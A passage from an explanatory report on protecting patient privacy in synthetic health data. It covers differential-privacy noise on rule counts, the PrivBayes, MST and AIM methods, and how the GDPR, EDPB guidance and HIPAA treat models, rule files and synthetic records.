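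Other features of the data would make this harder. The earlier steps in Emil's treatment, such as the wait between his operation and radiotherapy, would blend in with those of other men. The module contains no real birthdays or places of residence. An attacker would need to know something quite specific about his treatment, and might learn little beyond the names of the drugs.

The module may contain rules of this kind, because the treatment histories varied so much that some drug combinations probably occur only once or twice. Anyone can check by searching the published file for waits whose upper and lower limits are equal.

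A more general problem would arise if the limits of the waiting times were true minimums and maximums, because each limit would then be one real patient's value, even for common treatments. The averaging that Appenzeller and colleagues mention may have blended several patients' values, but an average over one occurrence is still that patient's value.

The check therefore does not support Appenzeller and colleagues' conclusion that the rules reveal nothing about individual cases. To support it, they would have to count the patients behind every transition and waiting time, then look for smaller groups that a reader could calculate from the published numbers.

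## Adding noise to the rules

A registry can add random noise to the counts behind its rules before calculating any probabilities. This gives rules computed from patient records the same kind of privacy guarantee that noisy training gives a neural network. Every later step uses only the noisy counts, so the registry can publish the rule file and generate any number of synthetic patients without weakening the guarantee.

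### From counts to probabilities

Suppose 14 women in a registry have a tumour at a rare site. Ten had an operation next, and four did not. Each woman belongs to exactly one of these counts, so adding or removing her record changes that count by 1.

The program adds noise from a Laplace distribution to each count:

p(x) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

The probability of a given amount of noise falls by a factor of e^ε for every step of 1 away from zero. A noisy count of 11.2 is therefore e^ε times as probable when the true count is 10 as when it is 9, which is the largest ratio that differential privacy allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

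The program then sets negative counts to zero and divides each count by the total of the noisy counts. It can't use the true number of patients because that number is itself sensitive, as Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks*.

This table shows the result if the noise happens to be +1.2 and −0.9, and again with five times as much noise.

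| Group | Noise | Operation | No operation | Probability of an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 patients | none | 10 | 4 | 71.4% |
| 14 patients | +1.2, −0.9 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 78.3% |
| 14 patients | +6.0, −4.5 | 16.0 | −0.5, set to 0 | 100% |
| 1,400 patients | none | 1,000 | 400 | 71.4% |
| 1,400 patients | +1.2, −0.9 | 1,001.2 | 399.1 | 71.5% |
| 1,400 patients | +6.0, −4.5 | 1,006.0 | 395.5 | 71.8% |

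The error in a probability is roughly the noise divided by the size of the group. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, the error is about 0.10 in a group of 14 and 0.001 in a group of 1,400.

The larger noise is more realistic, because a patient usually contributes to several tables. Emil, the invented glioblastoma patient, adds one to the table of tumour sites and one to each of four tables of next events: after diagnosis, after the operation, after radiotherapy and after chemotherapy. If the registry splits an ε of 1 evenly over these five tables, each gets 0.2, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 7.1. The typical error is then 0.005 in the group of 1,400 but 0.5 in the group of 14, which makes that group's probability meaningless. This protection therefore reduces accuracy most for rare diseases. A group needs about 700 patients to keep the error to one percentage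 point, and Appenzeller and colleagues had 1,441 patients in total.

The noise has to be large enough to hide even the patient who contributes the most, so the program needs a fixed limit on each patient's contributions. Appenzeller and colleagues kept only the first treatment of each type, which would help, although they did it for other reasons. Without this rule, a patient with ten operations could change many more counts.

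Gaussian noise is better when there are many tables, because its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of tables rather than in proportion to the number itself. *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Gaussian noise is smaller once the number of tables exceeds roughly ln(1/δ) + ε, which is about 13 tables for an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001.

### Waiting times and empty branches

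Noise works well on counts because one patient can change a count only by 1. It works less well on the longest wait for radiotherapy, which a single patient can raise from 200 days to 1,000. The registry can instead choose intervals in advance, such as 0 to 2 weeks and 2 to 4 weeks, and count the patients in each.

For mean survival, the program first has to cap each patient's value. If it counts anything over five years as 1,825 days, one patient can change the sum by at most 1,825 days. With an ε of 1 for this sum alone, the noise causes an error in the mean of about 184 days for 14 patients and 2 days for 1,400. A lower cap would reduce the noise but understate the survival of the patients who live longest.

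Branches that nobody took also need noise. If the program published only the drug combinations that occur in the data, including Emil's combination would reveal that somebody received it. The program therefore has to start from a list of all possible combinations, and noise makes many of the empty ones appear to have patients. At an ε of 1, a thousand empty combinations would produce about 500 patients who never existed.

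The usual remedy is to drop or merge branches with a low noisy count. The program must not use the true count for this. If it deleted every group with fewer than ten patients before adding noise, one patient could raise a group's count from nine to ten and so determine whether it appeared in the module, and the guarantee would fail. A minimum group size like Appenzeller and colleagues' would have to apply to noisy counts.

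Updates also use up privacy budget. If a registry publishes new rules every year at an ε of 1, a patient who stays in the data for ten years has a total ε of up to 10.

### PrivBayes, MST and AIM

General methods for turning noisy counts into synthetic records all choose some statistics, measure them with noise, fit a model to the noisy values and sample records from the model. The statistics are usually marginals, tables that count how many people have each combination of values in a few columns. Each person falls into exactly one cell, so each cell needs no more noise than if it were the only one measured, for the same privacy guarantee. The methods differ mainly in which tables they choose.

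PrivBayes comes closest to a rule-based generator. It arranges the columns in a network where each depends on a few earlier ones. In Bao and colleagues' example, age determines the probabilities for the highest school grade, and the grade determines those for income. The program chooses the network using noisy scores of how strongly each pair of columns is related, adds noise to the table for each column and the columns it depends on, and converts the tables into probabilities. A person could read these probabilities as rules. But the example network loses any link between age and income that doesn't run through schooling.

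*Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes MST, the method that Golob and colleagues attacked, which uses tables of two columns. MST first measures every column separately and merges all values whose noisy count is below three times the standard deviation of the noise into a single value, "other". It then selects the strongest pairs of columns that connect all the columns without forming a loop. For a table with 22 columns, it selects 21 of the 231 possible pairs, and the model infers the rest.

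They illustrate the fitting step with data on 1,000 people from the 1940 US census. They measured two tables, sex by labour force and labour force by school attendance, adding noise with a standard deviation of 50.

| Group | True count | Noisy count | Count in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the labour force | 316 | 244 | 255 |
| Women in the labour force | 23 | −21 | 0 |
| Women outside the labour force | 282 | 318 | 315 |
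| Women attending school | 103 | not measured | 219 |

Fitting made the two tables consistent with each other and brought them closer to the truth overall, without reducing privacy. But the model had no women in the labour force and more than twice as many women at school as the real data. Part of this error came from the assumption that sex and school attendance are related only through the labour force. With exact counts, that assumption would have given 126 women at school, so most of the error came from the noise.

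Merging is a particular problem for rare diseases. When the program generates records, it distributes "other" evenly among the values it merged, so a diagnosis with 12 patients and one with none would become equally common.

AIM lets the user specify which tables matter and selects them one at a time. It starts with single columns. In each round it estimates how much it would gain by measuring another table, which is the current model's error on that table minus the error that the noise would cause:

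expected gain = current error − √(2/π) · σ · number of cells

σ is the standard deviation of the noise. AIM scores each table by multiplying the gain by a weight for the table's relevance. It usually picks a table with a high score, but the choice is partly random because it could itself reveal information about patients. With 1,400 patients and a σ of 5, a table with 1,000 cells has an expected noise error of about 3,990. The model's error can't exceed 2,800, twice the number of patients, so measuring this table would make the data worse. AIM therefore tends to use small tables when there are few patients or the privacy budget is small.

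| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | Each column's dependence on a few others | Direct links that the network leaves out |
| MST | Single columns and the strongest pairs | Most relationships among three or more columns; differences between rare values |
| AIM | The tables that the user asks for, as far as the budget allows | Relationships nobody asked for; large tables with small counts |

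All three need columns with a limited number of values, so they have to group ages or laboratory results into ranges first.

An earlier version of MST won a 2018 competition held by NIST, the US standards institute. MST itself was later scored on the same census data, and its error was 0.10 at an ε of 1, compared with 0.17 for PrivBayes. At an ε of 8, the errors were only slightly lower, at 0.09 and 0.15. Each dataset had over 200,000 people, so noise was a minor problem, and most of the remaining error probably came from relationships that the models left out.

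McKenna, Mullins and colleagues later compared AIM with these methods on six datasets, scoring how well each preserved every table of three columns. On average, AIM's error was 8.4 times smaller than MST's and 2.6 times smaller than that of an improved PrivBayes. But AIM is slow, and took nine hours on a dataset of about 305,000 fire-service records at an ε of 1. It can also calculate an upper limit on the error in each requested table without using more of the privacy budget. In their test, every true error was below this limit, but the limit was typically four to eight times too high. A researcher could at least use the limit to tell which tables are reliable.

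### Comparison with privately trained networks

For ordinary tables, adding noise to counts usually works better than adding it to the training of a neural network. DP-SGD, the standard form of noisy training, uses some of the privacy budget at every training step, whereas a count needs noise only once. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, reaches the same conclusion but notes that PATE-GAN remains competitive on tables with many columns. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025), the count-based method AIM did better than a privately trained version of the diffusion model TabDDPM on three measures, usually by a wide margin.

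There is less evidence from health data, but it supports the same conclusion. In Öztürk and colleagues' cancer data, a model fitted to noisy counts lost much less usefulness than a variational autoencoder trained with noise at the same ε.

Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*. They generated synthetic patients from two studies, with 1,925 and 3,593 people in the training data and about 20 columns. They ran DataSynthesizer, which builds a network of columns much as PrivBayes does, with ε from 5 to 200. They also ran TableDiffusion, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD, with ε from 1 to 100. On the larger study, TableDiffusion had the second-lowest utility of all the datasets even at an ε of 100, so at least four of the five private versions of DataSynthesizer must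 have done better, some with a much smaller ε.

But DataSynthesizer did not solve the problem of small datasets. It closely reproduced the known correlations between memory tests and biomarkers without differential privacy, but adding differential privacy weakened them markedly, even at an ε of 5 or more, which is already a weak guarantee. A researcher studying Alzheimer's disease could not have relied on either private method.

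Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison for health data, *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*. They tested 11 generators, including PrivBayes and two private GANs, on nine mostly medical datasets, and none was best overall. They chose the GANs' ε for each dataset by checking how useful the results were, which makes it harder to compare methods at equal privacy. The check also uses the real data an extra time, and the stated ε does not cover that use.

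Count-based methods can also fail for practical reasons. *Synthetic data for privacy-preserving clinical risk prediction* (2024) reports that PrivBayes could not handle the size of the study's dataset, so the study used GANs. *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials* (2025) preferred GANs because they gave the most robust utility in preliminary tests, and added PrivBayes because it is designed for privacy.

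Neural networks have a clearer advantage when most columns are strongly correlated, as they often are in sensor data. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2025) shows this with MargNet, which measures noisy tables as AIM does but trains a neural network to reproduce them. On three ordinary datasets about census respondents, bank customers and loans, AIM was still the most accurate, and a GAN trained with DP-SGD was almost useless at an ε of 5 or less. On artificial data with 50 strongly correlated columns and an ε of 10, MargNet's error was 26% lower than AIM's. Because AIM has to keep its model small enough to compute, it left about 80% of the column pairs unmeasured in a similar dataset with 30 columns.

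MargNet also did better on measurements from body-worn sensors when ε was at least 5. Each record in that data covers a single moment, so the privacy guarantee applies to each moment rather than to the person. Still, the result matters for hospitals because it suggests that private neural generators perform poorly largely because noise is added during training. A network that receives only noisy counts can't memorize a patient's record, however many weights it has.

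### Other protections for rules

Most publishers of rules use simpler protections than differential privacy.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Rules computed from one or two patients | Small groups that a reader can find by subtraction; rules with a probability of 100% |
| Rounding | Working back from an exact percentage to the size of a group | Rules with a probability of 100%; attacks that combine many rounded numbers |
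| Merging rare categories | Rules about one patient's unusual drug or tumour site | Groups whose members all share a diagnosis |
| Expert review | Oddities that a person can spot, such as a wait of 28 to 28 days | Calculations that combine hundreds of rules |
| Using only public statistics | Any new leak from patient records | Leaks in the published figures themselves |
| Noise on counts | All attacks, to the extent that ε limits them | Programming errors; harm from true patterns in the population |

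Rounding the counts gives less protection than it seems to. Rounding to the nearest ten produces errors of up to 5, and in a registry of 1,000 patients, errors of that size would not stop Dinur and Nissim's attack if the attacker had enough counts. A rule file contains far fewer counts, but a publisher can't calculate from the rounding alone how much protection the smaller number gives. With noise, the publisher can use the total ε to see how the risk grows with each additional table.

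Neither minimum group sizes nor merging protects Boris, because everyone in his group has hepatitis C. Golob and colleagues recall that this weakness of k-anonymity led to a stricter requirement, ℓ-diversity, under which each group must also contain several different values of the sensitive attribute. A publisher could apply ℓ-diversity to rules by forbidding probabilities near 100%, but would then have to distort rules that describe good medical practice. With noise, a probability of 100% can stay in the file because it no longer proves that everyone in the group has the attribute. In the example of the 14 women, the noisy rule gave a 100% probability of an operation, although four of the women had none.

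Adding some noise is not enough. The amount must be calculated from ε and the number of counts each patient can affect. Mao and colleagues report that their attack on published counts still performed well at different noise levels. Pilgram and colleagues' expert panel agreed that ε adequately measures risk only when it is close to zero, and recommended testing differentially private data with the same attacks as any other synthetic data.

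For a rare disease, the best approach is probably to combine noise with other protections. The registry can take the sex ratio and the frequency of the disease from public statistics, which uses none of its privacy budget. It can merge drugs with the same active ingredient, as long as it chooses the groups from medical knowledge without looking at the patients' records. It then needs noise only for the few remaining tables, and can pool data with other registries so that each group includes more patients. Experts can use the medical literature to correct implausible noisy rules without weakening the privacy guarantee, but checking the rules against the real records would weaken it.

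## How data protection law treats models, rules and synthetic records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person, and not to anonymous data. A registry that wants to publish a trained model, a rule file or synthetic patient records therefore has to determine whether what it is publishing is personal or anonymous. Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, point out that no legislation specifically governs synthetic data in health care, so the answer depends on general tests.

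### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The fullest explanation of this test is in the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. People count as identified, even without their names, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

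The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted three reasons for ignoring a method of identification: it is impossible, it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or the law forbids it. A ban in a contract carries less weight, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. Its list of possible attackers includes neighbours, colleagues, investigative journalists and criminals.

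A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. Most of the leakage tests in earlier sections report averages, which can't establish this. However, the EDPB does not count an attack that guesses correctly about one person if the attacker can't tell which guess was correct.

Anonymous data can also become personal again if better attacks or new outside data make identification likely. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks cheaper and recommends reassessing anonymity regularly.

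### The judgment in C-413/23 P

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case concerns Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It pseudonymised some of the comments, replacing names with codes and keeping the key, and sent them to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them their data would be shared with Deloitte.

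On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, with no further analysis needed. It also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anybody. But the duty to tell people who the recipients of their data will be arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on what that organisation can identify, not what the recipient can. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, which had ruled for the Single Resolution Board.

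Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. The records remain personal data for the hospital, which has the key, but may be anonymous for the institute. If the hospital had collected the data directly from patients, it would still have to tell them about the institute.

This helps much less with open publication. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court took into account what investigative journalists could find out, because they were among the release's intended readers. Appenzeller and colleagues published their glioblastoma module as open source, so its readers could include a patient's former employer.

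### Trained models

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether an AI model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it does not always do so, because information about people in the training data can remain "absorbed" in the model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

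A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the training patients directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. This must hold for every person in the training data. Authorities decide case by case, and may require less testing for a model that only a hospital's own staff can use than for one that anybody can download.

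The EDPB lists evidence that a developer can offer to show that a model is anonymous, including differential privacy, the amount of training data relative to the number of weights, and tests against known attacks. None of this evidence is conclusive. The EDPB gives no acceptable value of ε, and it accepts a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. This weakens Zhumagambetov and colleagues' argument that failed attacks can show that a generator's output is anonymous. If the documentation does not convince the data protection authority, the authority can find that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

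Dar and colleagues' diffusion model, which copied about a third of its training X-rays, would probably not count as anonymous, since an attacker with another X-ray of the same patient might recognize the copy. A hospital that published such a model would be disclosing health data, for which the GDPR requires both a legal basis and one of the special exemptions for sensitive data. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a model that was trained unlawfully but then made anonymous.

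### Computing rules and publishing them

Appenzeller and colleagues state that rules usually carry no specific data protection requirements. Separating the computation of the rules from their release helps to test this claim.

Computing rules from patient records is processing of personal data, even if the result is anonymous. The EDPB explicitly treats anonymisation in general as processing that needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exemption. The registry can usually rely on those it already has if the work belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. It also has to inform patients and document what it did. Training a neural generator on the same records involves the same duties, so rules have no advantage at this stage. Data protection requirements had already limited the detail of ages and dates in Appenzeller and colleagues' records. A developer who writes a module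 from published statistics avoids these duties because the work uses no patient records.

The finished rules are aggregate data, which the EDPB considers generally harder to attack than individual records but not automatically anonymous. In one of its examples, a company reports total salaries of €550,000 for its six engineers and €480,000 for a team made up of five of them. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

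The draft guidelines contain three criteria. Data that meet all of them are safely anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis.

| Criterion | When data fail it | Example in a rule file |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | They contain a combination of values that belongs to one person | A branch based on one patient |
| No linkage | Somebody can connect a person's record to other data about them | A treatment time that matches a period of sick leave |
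| No inference | They reveal something about a particular person that general knowledge would not | The drugs that this patient received |

A publisher can check the third criterion by producing the data twice, with and without one person's record, and seeing whether the inference still works. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. For a neural generator, each check means training another model. A program that computes rules should run much faster, so a registry with 1,441 patients could plausibly repeat the calculation once for each patient, leaving out that patient's record.

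Emil, the invented patient with a unique combination of drugs, would fail this check because the rules about his drugs would disappear from the module without his record. The module is public, so his former employer could use those rules to learn what he was treated with. The rules would therefore probably be personal data. The EDPB adds that a dataset mixing personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless the publisher handles the parts separately, so a few rules like Emil's could bring the whole file under the GDPR. The registry could avoid this by deleting or merging those rules before release.

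Boris is a harder case because everyone in his group has hepatitis C. If the group has thousands of members, the inference comes from a pattern in the population and would be the same without him. If it has only three, the two remaining men are poor evidence about anyone else. In a similar example, the EDPB imagines a manager who learns that every member of a team gave the company culture a low score. The EDPB concludes that this information relates to each member individually, but the draft doesn't specify how large a group must be before such a result counts as general knowledge.

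Appenzeller and colleagues' statement therefore holds for modules based on published statistics. It is wrong about computing rules from patient records. It holds for releasing those rules only if someone has checked that no rule exposes a patient, and the check by Appenzeller and colleagues was too narrow to show that.

A lawyer could argue either way about whether a rule file computed from patient records is an AI model under the 2024 opinion, which covers models that learn from data through training. Calculating probabilities for 418 states from registry reports resembles fitting a simple statistical model. The classification makes little difference, because the general test applies to the file in either case.

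### Synthetic records

Records from Synthea's standard modules are the easiest to classify. They never related to a real person, so they are anonymous even if one resembles someone by chance.

If a registry computed the rules from its patients' data, the synthetic records can reveal no more about them than the rules do, so anonymous rules produce anonymous records. A small synthetic file may be anonymous even if the rules are not.

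The publisher of a neural generator's output has to consider whether it copies real records. The EDPB treats synthetic data much as it treats AI models. They fail the inference criterion if someone can use them to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own record. Some developers check each output. Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, for example, trained a diffusion model on eye photographs and filtered out synthetic images that were too easy to link to a real person. On a dataset of 2,000 photographs of 704 people, the filter detected over 97% of the images that posed a privacy threat. The legal standard applies to every patient, including those whose images the filter misses.

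### The two HIPAA routes

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors two ways to de-identify patient data.

The HIPAA Privacy Rule gives a hospital two ways to de-identify patient records. The first is to remove 18 listed identifiers, which include names, exact dates and usually the last two digits of the ZIP code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use the remaining data to identify a patient. The second is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is a very small risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient, even by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. The regulation does not define "very small" as a number.

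HIPAA's list of identifiers suits tables of patients better than models or rules. Emil's wait of 28 days is not a date, so it could stay. The last item covers any other unique identifying characteristic, and a lawyer could argue that this includes a one-off drug combination. The list offers even less protection for trained models, because a hospital can remove the identifiers and then train the model. HIPAA then no longer restricts the training data, so it normally doesn't restrict the model either, even if the model has memorized every record. The same model could still be personal data in the EU. Expert determination is the better route for a model or a detailed rule file, because the expert can consider actual attacks.

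HIPAA also explicitly allows hospitals to use patient records to create de-identified data. An American hospital therefore doesn't need separate permission from patients to compute rules from their records, but a European hospital has to identify a legal basis for doing so.

### Official thresholds

Official bodies often set a minimum size for the groups in published health statistics, but they do not agree on one.

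| Body | Type of release | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (US) | Statistics from its patient data | No counts from 1 to 10, and no percentages that reveal such a count |
| National Health Service (England) | Hospital statistics below national level | Counts from 1 to 7 hidden, others rounded to the nearest 5 |
| European Medicines Agency and Health Canada | Clinical trial reports | Risk of identifying a patient no higher than 9% |

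The American requirement is the most useful for rule files because it also covers percentages. A rule that 98.77% of 81 patients had an operation would violate it, since a reader can work out that one patient did not.

*A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* (Guitart, 2026) cites the 9% threshold as a possible benchmark for synthetic data. The two agencies introduced it for a different purpose, the publication of trial documents submitted by drug companies. It is roughly the chance of picking the right person from a group of 11 whose records look alike (9.1%). Appenzeller and colleagues' minimum group size of ten would give a risk of 10%, just over the threshold, but their smallest actual group had 14 patients, which gives 7.1%. Both figures cover only sex, tumour site and death. For Emil's drugs, the group has one member, so the risk is 100%.

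The threshold applies to the risk that somebody matches a record to a person. It does not protect Boris, whose diagnosis is obvious without a match, and a developer can't compare it with the AUC of a membership attack. It also doesn't settle the question under the GDPR, because the EDPB gives no number for an "insignificant" risk. Medical regulators differ too. According to Guitart, the US Food and Drug Administration has proposed privacy metrics as part of a scorecard for synthetic data, while guidance associated with its British counterpart prioritizes fidelity and relies on secure access to limit disclosure.

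### Where lawyers disagree

The main dispute is about how far anonymity depends on who holds the data. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) treats the 2025 judgment as a reason to permit more sharing when re-identification is only theoretical. The EDPB accepts that anonymity depends on the holder, but adds that if a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to somebody who may be able to identify the patients, the data can count as personal for the recipient too. A hospital that shares a model with one institute therefore has to consider who else might receive it.

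In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and by February 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the change. B9+ (2026), a group of business federations from eleven EU countries, protested that dropping the change would undermine one of the package's main simplifications. Tar (2026) describes a September compromise that kept the existing definition but specified that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that can't identify the people they describe.

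The Council agreed its position on 21 October. It keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so negotiations on the final text could not begin. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the anonymisation guidelines were also still a draft, open for public comment until 30 October. Publishers who had assessed their data under the previous (2014) guidance would not have to repeat the assessment. In December, SYNTHIA, the European project on synthetic health data, was still presenting the question of when such data are anonymous as open.
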